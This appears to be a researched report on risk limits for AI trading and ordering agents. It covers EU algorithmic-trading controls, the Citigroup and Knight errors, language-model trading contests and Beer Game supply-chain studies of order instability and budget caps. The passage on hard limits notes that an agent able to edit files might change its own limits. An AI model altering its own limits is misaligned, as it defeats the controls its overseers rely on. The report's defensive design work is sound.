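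Article 15 requires five controls on orders before they reach a market:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced outside a set range, both singly and over a period of time |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders that are unusually large in money |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders that are unusually large in shares or other units |
| Message limit | Prevents a firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations |
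| Execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee switches it back on |

The limits on value and volume overlap, but each can catch errors that the other misses. A value limit needs a price, which was missing from the Citigroup trader's screen. A volume limit works without one, but the same number of shares may be trivial in one company and enormous in another. The throttle suits a fault like Knight's, in which every order looks normal and only the repetition shows that something is wrong.

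The regulation also requires limits on market and credit risk, based on the firm's capital, strategy and risk tolerance. A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how ESMA expects firms to apply these rules. It draws on a 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators, which followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where Citigroup had sold some of its shares. Most firms had the controls, but they set and governed them differently, and not always robustly.

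ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software decides the timing, price or quantity of an order, even when a person approves each order before it goes out. The EU's algorithmic trading rules therefore cover an AI agent that proposes orders for an employee to approve. They don't cover software that only points out an opportunity, which a person then trades without an algorithm.

### Who may change a limit

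ESMA calls a limit hard only if traders can't get past it by overriding it, changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Even with a colleague's permission, a blocked order can't go through until the firm has reviewed the limit itself. The firm's risk and compliance teams must take part in any change to the limit.

The European Commission lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The exception covers only that trade, and the limit itself doesn't change. An organisation running an AI agent could copy this rule, because a limit raised for one urgent order often stays raised.

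Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it. The traders were therefore setting a limit intended to restrain them, although the PRA does not link these changes to the 2022 error.

ESMA recommends that overriding a soft limit should take some effort, for example by having the trader enter the order's details again. That might not have caught the Citigroup error, because the trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong box a second time. Asking for the basket's value in dollars would have been a better test, since the trader's answer of $58 million would not have matched the $196 billion on the screen. ESMA also recommends alerting monitoring staff when one person triggers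 many soft limits, and the Citigroup trader triggered more than 600 at once.

ESMA wants hard limits written into the trading algorithm's code where possible. This works for a conventional algorithm, which can't rewrite itself, but an agent that can edit files might change its own limits, so they should be kept outside the agent.

### Setting the numbers

The regulation does not give figures for most limits. ESMA expects each firm to document its method for setting them and support it with data. The method should account for the kind of trading, the assets and markets, the firm's tolerance for risk, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. It should also cover all the signals that might prompt the system to trade, including those from generative AI.

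Liquidity is how easily shares can be traded without moving the price. Suppose $400 million of one company's shares change hands on a normal day and $2 million of another's. A $1 million order is 0.25% of the first company's daily trading and half of the second's. A single cap in dollars will be too tight for the first or too loose for the second. A cap of 5% of normal daily trading allows $20 million in the first and $100,000 in the second.

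The right level for a limit changes with market volatility. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The firm set the threshold at 5%, then raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings. The increase was defensible because a tight limit would have interrupted ordinary trades, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022. On the day of the error, the system suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have caught more. An expiry date on the 15% threshold would have forced the firm to review it.

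A firm can turn its risk tolerance into a trading limit by estimating how much a mistake would cost. Citigroup lost $48 million on $1.4 billion of mistaken sales, or about 3.4%. A firm that can accept losing $500,000 in a day could use the same percentage to cap an agent's daily trading at around $15 million. This is only a rough guide, because the percentage depends on the market and rises as orders become larger relative to normal trading.

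ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit blocks something and to use these figures when they revise the limit. ESMA also considers it good practice to measure how a firm's orders affect prices during the day and adjust limits accordingly. Letting software tighten limits automatically would be safer than letting it loosen them, because a faulty data feed could cause the software to raise a limit just when the firm needs it.

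### Why a cap on each order is not enough

Trading algorithms usually divide a large order into slices so that it doesn't move the price. Traders call the original the parent order and the slices child orders. A cap that applies only to the slices doesn't limit their total.

Suppose a firm's agent has to sell 120,000 shares at $50 each, or $6 million in all. The algorithm splits the sale into 300 orders of 400 shares, worth $20,000 each, and sends one every ten seconds. The firm blocks any single order worth more than $500,000.

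In one kind of failure, the agent adds a zero and asks to sell 1.2 million shares. The algorithm still makes 300 slices, now worth $200,000 each. Every slice is under the cap, so the firm sells $60 million of shares. A $10 million cap on the parent order would stop the order before the first sale.

A cap on the parent does not help if the order is correct but the algorithm loses count. Imagine that it never registers its completed sales and goes on sending slices of $20,000 for eight hours. It would send 2,880 of them, worth $57.6 million, all under a valid parent order for $6 million. The repair is a running total. Before each slice goes out, a separate system checks that

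q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q

where Q is the number of shares in the parent order and q₁ to qₙ are the sizes of all the slices so far, including the new one. The 301st slice would bring the total to 120,400 shares, so the system blocks it.

The agent might also issue the same order twelve times, perhaps because it receives no confirmation and tries again. Each parent order is valid and has its own correct running total, so only a cap on their combined value will help. With a daily cap of $15 million, the system accepts two orders and refuses the third, which would take the total to $18 million.

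| Failure | Cap on slices only | With a parent cap added | With a running total added | With a daily cap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra zero | $60 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lost count | $57.6 million | $57.6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Order issued 12 times | $72 million | $72 million | $72 million | $12 million |

ESMA expects firms to limit both parent and child orders and to check the running total to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The European Commission requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. If the total included only completed trades, an agent could send many orders in the seconds before the first confirmation arrived.

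The running total must also be independent of the algorithm it checks. Part of Knight's order system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the router sending the slices never received this information. A daily cap should add purchases and sales instead of subtracting one from the other. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in others. Subtracting gives $350 million, but the firm was exposed to price changes on $6.65 billion.

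Budget caps on agents that order stock follow the same principle as these cumulative limits.

### First deployment and load tests

Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, Article 8 of the regulation requires it to set limits on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of markets. The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has worked well in another market. A new agent might start with five stocks on one exchange, 100 orders a day and positions of up to $500,000.

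The regulation does not specify what evidence should allow a firm to widen these limits. Knight's rollout shows why that matters. The firm installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days. The trading programme that would use the code did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the code handled real orders.

Once a year, firms must test their systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test also covers the emergency cancellation function, the limits, and the monitoring procedures. ESMA accepts that testing the full cycle, from creating an order to processing it afterwards, is harder than sending many messages, and asks for reasonable assurance.

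A realistic test at Citigroup would have sent 284 alerts to the covering desk in six seconds and measured how long it took someone to find the trader. The PRA found that the firm had tested its algorithms one system at a time. Following a test order from one system to the next could have revealed that an oversized basket would pass through the order system in London but not in New York.

Testing at twice the recent peak is a sensible minimum for growth in ordinary business, but it does little to show whether a firm could handle a runaway algorithm. A firm whose busiest day had 50,000 orders would test with 100,000. In May 2021, a faulty Citigroup system sent about 600 orders a second for one stock, a rate that reaches 100,000 in less than three minutes. Firms need the message limit and the throttle for that case, and should test whether these controls stop the orders as well as whether the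 servers can handle them.

### Retesting after a change

That 2021 incident began in January, when Citigroup's business side asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the order router that duplicated those of an earlier system. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's checks for repeated orders, unusual volumes and unusual prices. Four months later, the router generated 1,066,493 orders from a single client order before staff cancelled it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. Citigroup's monitoring depended on notifications from the control that the bug had disabled, so the lack of notifications looked normal.

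European rules require a firm to test an algorithm again after any material change. ESMA defines this broadly, as anything that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the law. Its examples include:

- new rules for deciding price, timing or quantity;
- a different way of slicing or routing orders;
- use in a new market or type of asset;
- changed limits, alerts or shutdown rules;
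- a new data feed or supplier;
- retraining a machine learning component.

Changing a limit is therefore a reason to retest, just as changing the algorithm is. After the January change, testers could have sent the router two identical orders and checked whether it blocked the second.

ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm tests an agent that may sell at up to 1% below the last price, then loosens this tolerance each week by 5% of its current value. If the firm retests only after a change of more than 10%, no weekly change requires a test. After 20 weeks, the tolerance is 2.65% (1% multiplied by 1.05 to the power of 20). The firm can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one tested instead of the last one used. The second weekly change would then require a new test, because the tolerance would be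 10.25% above its tested value.

A language-model agent is harder to compare this way, because a revised prompt or an updated model can't be summarized by a single number. The firm can instead keep a fixed set of past situations, run each new version on them, and count how many decisions differ from those of the last tested version.

### Language models trading real money

Since 2025, several groups have given language models real money to trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the AI research company Nof1 ran and describes in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. To test whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance, Nof1 gave six models the same prompt and $10,000 each. The models made a decision every three minutes and could trade only six crypto assets on one exchange, according to the blog post *Zero alpha*. These restrictions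 resemble the limits on instruments and markets in Article 8.

The first season ended on 3 November 2025, after what Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* describes as just over a fortnight. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
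| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the six models lost about 30% of their money. The ranking is weak evidence about which model trades best, because each had one run in one market. Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour, so a different wording might have changed the ranking. A later season added US shares and put $320,000 into the market, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*.

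*Prediction Arena* (2026) reports a longer trial on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on the outcomes of real events. Six models again had $10,000 each and instructions to maximise profit, and they traded every 15 to 45 minutes. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), all six lost between 16% and 31% of their money over 57 days. No separate system set the size of their bets or limited their risk. The models had full control within their accounts, and the account balance was their owner's main protection.

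*Beyond Forecasting* proposes a different design, Raven-Agent, in which a language model estimates the probability of an event and conventional software chooses the trade, sets its size and enforces the risk limits. The model can't override that software. This is a sound way to build a hard limit, although a cap on bet size only slows a poor forecaster's losses and doesn't improve the forecasts. Nobody has yet run the two designs on the same decisions, so we don't know whether the missing limits caused the losses in Prediction Arena.

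*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers one of the largest trials, in which users funded 3,505 accounts with ether, a cryptocurrency. Each account had one agent, which could trade only 12 tokens, and users could not place trades themselves. Software around the model turned the user's wishes into actions within set limits, rejected invalid trades and recorded what happened. The paper argues that reliability depends on this software as well as on the model.

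Every trade in that system carried a 2.3% fee, so an agent that bought a token and sold it again needed the price to rise by about 4.8% to break even. With fees this high, an agent can stay within every limit on order size and still lose most of its money by trading too often. A limit on the number of trades, or on total fees, would address that directly.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers the same accounts over 21 days in February and March 2026, and a second group of more than 500 agents that traded crypto derivatives from June to August. The agents were poor at taking profits. Of all positions, 43.2% gained at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that closing positions automatically at a preset gain or loss, with no judgement by the model,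 would have improved the result by a modest 0.39% per position on average.

Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations to a range of leading models. They could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions, but some model families chose much more consistently than others. The consistency result may be more useful for setting limits, because a firm can anticipate a consistent agent's usual orders and set its limits just above them. An erratic agent needs either looser limits or more frequent review.

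Most of these trials were too short to show how agents behave in a crisis. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Jim Moran, a writer on investment data, considered most public experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Nof1's founder told the publication that giving a language model money and leaving it to trade was "not a thing yet". Newer models may well trade better than those in the early contests, but a better average return would not show how they handle market stress. If a severe crash comes once in 500 days on average, a 57-day trial has about an 11% chance of including one.

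Running more agents at once does not solve this problem. The 3,505 accounts all traded in the same market during the same three weeks, so they provide thousands of observations of agents' habits, but under only one set of market conditions. A firm could replay past crashes to its agent, although the recorded prices would not respond to the agent's orders. Live trials with $10,000 accounts have a similar weakness, since orders of that size rarely move a large market. Citigroup's mistaken sales coincided with a 4% fall in European shares within five minutes, and each fall in price changed the conditions for the next sale.

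## Supply chains: ordering agents and the effect of a budget cap

An ordering agent's mistakes spread more slowly than Citigroup's mistaken sales, which moved share prices within minutes. But the agent's mistakes still affect other firms, because every order is demand for a supplier, which may also use an agent. Researchers have tested language-model agents in simulated supply chains where orders pass along four firms in a row. A simple spending limit lowered costs for every model in the main study, by 3% to 41%.

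### The Beer Game

Many of these tests use the Beer Game, a classroom simulation that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain swings in production at General Electric. Four players form a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives a delivery and an order, ships what it can, and decides how many cases to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how many to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. A player is charged 0.50 a week for each case in stock and 1.00 a week for each case it owes. The players try to keep the total cost low.

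Delays make it hard to order the right amount. Suppose an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Customers who bought 4 cases a week start buying 8. For three weeks the retailer still receives only 4 cases a week, so it falls 4, then 8, then 12 cases behind. Ordering 12 cases a week for three weeks would cover both the new demand and the shortfall. But a retailer that forgets what it has already ordered will add the whole current shortfall to each week's order. It orders 12, then 16, then 20 cases, or 48 in total instead of 36.

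Orders to the wholesaler rise to 20 while customers are buying only 8. If the wholesaler makes the same mistake, it sends even larger orders to the distributor. This growth in order swings from one stage to the next is the bullwhip effect. When the surplus arrives, the players stop ordering and the swing reverses.

A standard remedy is the order-up-to rule, which planners also call a base-stock rule. Each week the player orders:

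target − (stock on hand + cases on the way − cases owed)

Counting the cases on the way stops the retailer from ordering them twice.

### Thirty runs of the same game

In 2025, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that language-model agents could run a whole supply chain, and that costs under the best set-up were 67% lower than those of student teams. In May 2026 the same researchers published a more technical study of how reliably agents do this. They ran each model 30 times through a 25-week game, with the same model at all four stages of the chain. The demand, prompts and rules were identical in every run.

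| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Variation (standard deviation ÷ mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The study's text gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, but its table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. This section uses the figures from the table, which is consistent with the standard deviation.

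A firm that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could have paid more than twice that amount in a bad run, even under normal market conditions. Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, cost less in its worst run than GPT-5 mini did on average. Even 30 runs could miss a rarer and more expensive result.

The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who played in 12 teams. Only seven teams played for 25 weeks, and the researchers excluded one whose costs reached 79,879. They report an average of 6,739 for the other six, but the individual results they list average 6,239. Either figure is well above GPT-5 mini's mean, but two teams with very high costs account for the difference, and the other four each had costs below that mean.

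People therefore produce tail outcomes too, and these can be worse than the agents'. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a clear bullwhip effect in teams of identical language-model agents, though their orders varied much less than those in earlier experiments with people. An agent can improve on a human team without being perfectly steady, but its owner needs to know how bad its worst runs are, because an exposure limit has to cover them.

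### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect describes orders that swing from week to week within one game. The researchers use "agent bullwhip" for a different kind of instability, in which the same agent makes different decisions in identical games and the chain magnifies the differences. To measure it, they fix a week and a stage, and calculate the variance of that stage's orders across all the runs. They then divide by the same figure for the stage below:

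Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) ÷ Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here qₖ,ₜ is the order that stage k places in week t, and r means that the variance is across runs. A ratio above 1 means that the instability grows on its way up the chain. These invented orders for week 15 show how it works:

| Stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Wholesaler | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
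| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 36 |

The ratio is 9 between retailer and wholesaler, and 4 between wholesaler and distributor. All three stages order 8 cases on average, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. The researchers also use the term when the variance at one stage grows from week to week. They found both patterns in Qwen-3 4B. By week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs of that model, while the factory's differed widely.

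Order variance has two possible sources, which the researchers separate with a standard identity:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

D is the path of customer demand. The first term is the variance caused by changes in demand, after averaging out the agent's inconsistency. The second is the variance that remains when demand is fixed. Every run in the study had the same demand, so any difference between runs must come from the agents and how the chain passes on their decisions.

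Those runs still included a jump in demand from 4 cases a week to 8, which might have set off the instability. The researchers therefore ran a further test in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation again increased up the chain and over time. A firm that sets limits by studying demand can therefore still get erratic orders from its agents, even if its customers are perfectly steady.

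### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. Neither reduced the variation between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median instead gave similar results.

The researchers attribute this to systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting goods already on the way. Voting removes occasional slips but can make a common error more frequent. If a model makes a mistake in 60% of its answers, the result of a majority vote over 100 answers will contain that mistake about 97% of the time.

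Their mathematical model also shows why a small amount of remaining inconsistency matters. Each stage forecasts demand, giving weight λ to the latest order it received, and sets its target stock at θ times the forecast. The target also varies at random, with variance σ². The variance of orders at stage k, with demand fixed, is then at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

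With θ = 4, λ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, Γ is about 3.3. The variance is at least 2 at the retailer and about 103 at the factory. If voting cut σ² by 90% at every stage, the factory's variance would still be about 10, five times the retailer's variance without voting. The model allows negative orders, which a real supplier would refuse, so it is more useful for showing the mechanism than for predicting the size of the variance.

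### What the budget cap changed

Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and did not let its orders exceed the remaining funds. An agent that runs out of stock may still try to place an enormous order, but it can buy only what it can pay for. The cap also protects the next stage, because a smaller panic order exaggerates demand less.

The effect differed between models. These are average costs in a 20-week version of the game:

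| Model | No cap | Budget cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | −3% |

The 2026 study's text attributes the last row to Qwen-3 4B, but its appendix labels the row Qwen2.5 3B, an older and smaller model. Either way, the model rarely over-ordered in a short game, so there was little over-ordering for the cap to prevent. Llama 4 Maverick also became more consistent, with variation falling from 46% to 37%.

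The 25-week results for Qwen-3 4B support the cap more strongly. The cap cut average cost by 22%, reduced variation from 26% to 12% and cut the cost of the worst run by 45%. An organisation that looked only at the 3% saving might have decided against the cap. Since a limit mainly affects the worst runs, its owner should measure its effect on those runs, over a period long enough for problems to build up.

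### Choosing the size of the cap

In the 25-week tests, the budget was twice total customer demand. Customers in the standard game buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, or 184 cases in 25 weeks. If the budget is measured in cases, each agent could order at most 368. The researchers could choose this number easily because they knew the demand in advance. They acknowledge that a real firm doesn't know its demand in advance, that a loose cap gives little protection, and that a tight one prevents a proper response to a real surge in demand.

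A budget for the whole game also doesn't restrict when the agent uses it. An agent could order 300 cases in one bad week and have only 68 left for the rest of the game. A business that continues indefinitely needs a limit that renews over time.

One option is to cap the quantity that the order-up-to rule uses, which is stock on hand plus goods on the way, minus goods owed. With a three-week delay and weekly orders, the agent needs to cover about four weeks of demand. If the firm considers 12 cases a week the highest plausible demand, the cap is 48 cases. An agent with empty shelves, 20 cases owed and 30 on the way could order 38 more. If customers asked for 8 cases the following week, it could order only 8 more, even if the backlog was still large.

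This cap is meant to stop the agent from mistakenly ordering the same goods repeatedly, but the researchers did not test it. The cap would cause shortages if demand really rose to 20 cases a week, so a blocked order should go to a person who can check whether the surge is real. The firm could set a soft limit at 40 cases to warn that person earlier.

### Training the agents together

The researchers also tried to correct Qwen-3 4B's behaviour through reinforcement learning. They had the model play groups of simulated games, compared the costs, and adjusted it so that it was more likely to make the decisions that led to lower costs. Training used random demand, and the test used the standard jump in demand from 4 cases to 8.

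In the global version, one shared model learned from the experience of all four stages. Copies of that model then ran the chain, each seeing only its own stage's information. In the local version, each stage trained its own model on its own costs.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or extra training | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap only | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
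| Global training only | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The figures for the cap's mean and worst run were calculated from the percentage reductions in the study. Global training lowered the average cost much more than the cap did, while the two had similar effects on variation. Adding the cap to the globally trained model brought only a small further improvement. Local training left the chain more expensive than no training, although the cap helped there too.

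The researchers attribute the difference to global training using the cost of the whole system. This is plausible, since a retailer can reduce its own shortages by over-ordering and leaving its suppliers to deal with the consequences. But their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They tried several ways of scoring decisions during global training and reported results from one that scored each agent on its own later costs. The shared model, which learned from every position in the chain, may therefore explain much of the improvement.

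A cap is easier to adopt than global training because it doesn't require access to the model or cost data from all four stages, which independent firms may refuse to share. Even a firm that can do the training should keep a cap, because I have no evidence about conditions outside the game and the cap adds almost no cost when the agent behaves well.

### Newer models and a limit that rarely applied

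GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick date from 2025, but newer models still have the problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash in another four-company chain. Customers bought about 12 units per period. The software blocked any order that exceeded one truck's capacity of 60 units or that the company could not afford.

The budget cap blocked only nine of 864 decisions, yet orders swung widely. Depending on the model and conditions, the variance of the retailer's orders averaged 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of production orders at the other end of the chain averaged 13 to 179 times. A typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units.

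None of those orders comes near the truck limit. They total 126 units, fewer than the roughly 144 that customers would buy over 12 periods, so a budget of twice demand would not have blocked any of them either. A budget cap prevents an agent from buying too much, but this agent bought a reasonable amount unevenly. To smooth its orders, the firm could limit how far each one departs from the recent average.

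Amar also ran the same demand twice with GPT-6 Luna. In one pair of runs, the variance ratio at the top of the chain was 8 and then 134. A fire at the supplier's plant appeared to make the factory's orders much more erratic in one set of runs but had almost no apparent effect in the other. The experiment covered only three demand patterns and 12 periods, too few to tell which result is right, but it shows how easily a firm could base a limit on a lucky run.

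In the first results, the software recorded an order of zero whenever a model failed to return a usable answer. DeepSeek failed 22 times in 288 decisions, sometimes because it used its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning. In a real supply chain, these false zeros would lead the supplier to think that demand had vanished. Ordering the recent average instead would be safer, provided the software also alerted someone.

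### A warning that made agents over-order

An agent that orders steadily in normal conditions may not respond sensibly to news. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) ran a version of the Beer Game with an importer behind a port. In normal weather, all four models placed orders that varied less than customer demand, on average, at every stage, so a test in normal weather alone would have found no bullwhip effect.

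The researchers then warned the agents of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days. Mean demand was 4 units a day, so the expected loss of supply was 0.5 × 3 × 4, or 6 units. In a simulation of simple ordering rules, the best response was for the importer alone to add about half that amount. The other stages had no reason to stock up because they could still receive goods from the importer.

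| Model | Extra orders, compared with a 6-unit buffer at the importer | Average rise in cost from the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 169 |

The middle column compares orders across the whole chain in cases where a second warning raised the probability to 70%. For scale, a chain using the order-up-to rule cost about 593 in normal weather. The experiment covered just ten demand patterns, so only the increases for the two Claude models were statistically clear. All four models ran with low reasoning effort and one prompt, so results might differ under other settings.

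Sonnet lost the most, although it did not order the most during the warning. It kept placing extra orders while the port was closed, when they could no longer help, and took little account of goods already on the way. Its wholesaler also drew stock from the importer, which then ran short. Joo and colleagues suggest checking, before an agent takes over restocking, whether it orders less when more goods are on the way. They also recommend testing the agent on false alarms, which caused between 44% and 90% of the losses.

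These results favour caps that vary by stage and circumstance. While a warning lasts, the firm could raise the importer's cap by 3 units and leave the wholesaler's and retailer's unchanged. Raising every cap by the same percentage would permit the competition for stock that hurt the chain. The importer's extra allowance should expire if the port stays open.

### Signals, fallback and authorisation

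A cap acts only when an order reaches it, so a firm also needs a way to notice trouble below the cap. Dai and colleagues work through an example in which a plant supplies a distribution centre. Demand, delivery time and the plant's capacity are all uncertain. An ordering policy decides how much to make and ship each period, subject to two basic accounts:

- plant stock next period = plant stock + production − shipments;
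- centre stock minus backlog next period = centre stock − backlog + arrivals − demand.

Production can't exceed capacity, and shipments can't exceed the goods available. The planner then follows the paper's general protocol, stress-testing the policy against bad but plausible conditions, and sets a limit on shortages. This limit can apply to the chance of a backlog in any period or to the average backlog in the worst few percent of outcomes.

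The second version deals with the worst outcomes more directly, by limiting their average backlog. Suppose the planner simulates 100 outcomes, and the five worst have backlogs of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 cases. Their average is 50, so the policy fails a limit of 40 even if the other 95 outcomes have no backlog. A limit on the chance of a backlog would count a shortage of one case the same as a shortage of 100.

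Once the policy is in use, the firm monitors four signals:

- service falling below its target;
- production repeatedly reaching the plant's capacity;
- sudden increases in delivery time;
- the variance of replenishment orders, compared with the variance of demand.

The responses follow Dai and colleagues' general scheme. Ordering falls back to a conservative base-stock rule, and if the problem persists, only people on a list drawn up in advance may authorise further commitments. The paper does not give threshold values. A firm might switch to the base-stock rule when order variance over the past 12 weeks exceeds five times demand variance, and require authorisation if the ratio stays above five for another four weeks.

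The last signal is unreliable when demand barely changes, as the constant-demand test shows. The variance of demand is then close to zero, so the ratio becomes very large or impossible to calculate. A firm with steady customers should also set an alarm on the variance of its orders.

The fallback rule needs its own test. In the typhoon study, an order-up-to rule with a fixed target passed demand on almost unchanged, with a variance ratio of at most 1.19. In Amar's game, an order-up-to rule that kept revising its target from recent orders amplified demand about sixfold at the retailer and 41-fold at the top of the chain. The games differ, but rules that raise their target whenever orders rise have a familiar flaw, which is that they count another firm's panic orders as real demand. A fixed target is therefore the safer starting point for a fallback.

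Changing the ordering rule does not remove goods the agent has already ordered. If demand is 8 cases a week, the target is 48 cases, and stock and deliveries on the way total 120, a base-stock rule will produce no orders for nine weeks. The supplier may need a warning, and the person in charge may prefer to spread the correction over a longer period.

Some firms may do better by always using a standard rule and letting a language model adjust its recommendations. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested this approach with Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 cases. The model scored 0.494 on its own and 0.538 when it received a standard rule's recommendation and could override it (higher is better). A natural operating limit would be to require a person's approval for any order that differs from the recommendation by more than a set amount, for example 25%.

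### What fixed rules leave out

The Beer Game has fixed prices and one product, which never spoils. Unfilled orders wait until stock arrives, whereas real customers may buy elsewhere. The agents choose only a quantity, so they can't pick an unreliable supplier or give away a discount, as an agent running a real shop can. Stock counts are always correct. The simulation can therefore show instability caused by ordering and delays, but it can't show that an agent is ready for a business in which other people react to it.

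In such a business, a budget cap might prevent a panic order but leave the firm short of stock. Suppose a supplier has two customers who each need 80 cases, but it has only 100 to share in proportion to their orders. If a cap holds one customer's agent to 80 while the other orders 160, the capped firm receives 33 cases and its rival 67. A supplier that shared goods according to past sales would remove the incentive to exaggerate orders, but the capped firm can't impose that rule alone.

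Dai and colleagues therefore treat simulations with language-model agents as evidence about a policy, and don't want firms to use simulated orders directly in operation. They say a firm should first check that the orders are feasible, test them under changed conditions, and set the rules for escalation and fallback. Long and colleagues likewise advise firms to start with pilots that have clear limits.

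A spending cap doesn't stop a procurement agent from accepting a bad contract that is within budget. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between language-model buyers and sellers. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that left them worse off than no deal in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% or less for stronger models. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models. Keeping the check for stronger models too would add little expense compared with what a single large contract can cost.

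### Evidence from real orders

By October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) was describing a move from agents that recommend products to agents that manage inventory and complete purchases. Measured results from real replenishment are harder to find. One of the better trials tested a related system that sets order quantities, using a small neural network with a few million parameters rather than a language-model agent.

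*ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which this system managed 331 snack products at the Chinese online retailer JD.com for 30 days in September 2025. Its holding costs were about 30% lower than those for similar products under the company's existing algorithm, and its products were in stock more often.

A second comparison also used figures from the previous September. It is more convincing because it allows for differences that already existed between the two groups of products before the trial, and its estimates are more cautious. Holding costs rose 3.7% from the year before for the new system's products and 22.05% for the others, a difference of about 18 percentage points. The estimated advantage in availability shrank from 2.29% to 0.47%.

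JD.com's managers chose the products, favouring those for which staff rarely changed automated orders. That was a sensible way to begin a deployment, but it does not show how the system would handle products that often need human judgement. A month of snack sales also provides little evidence about rare, extreme outcomes.

In tests on past data, the system ordered too cautiously during a major promotion, because its training had mostly rewarded good decisions in ordinary weeks. Zhao and colleagues trained it further on a small set of experts' decisions, which increased its saving over the existing algorithm from 9.9% to 11.2%. A budget cap based on ordinary weeks could also keep orders too low, so a firm should plan a temporary increase before a promotion, with an end date.

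The live trial could not measure lost sales, because JD.com's records show what customers bought, not what they would have bought if everything had been in stock. For the same reason, if a cap were too tight, a firm's accounts would show the savings from lower stock but not the lost sales. The firm can estimate those sales by logging every order the cap blocks and checking how long each product then stays out of stock.

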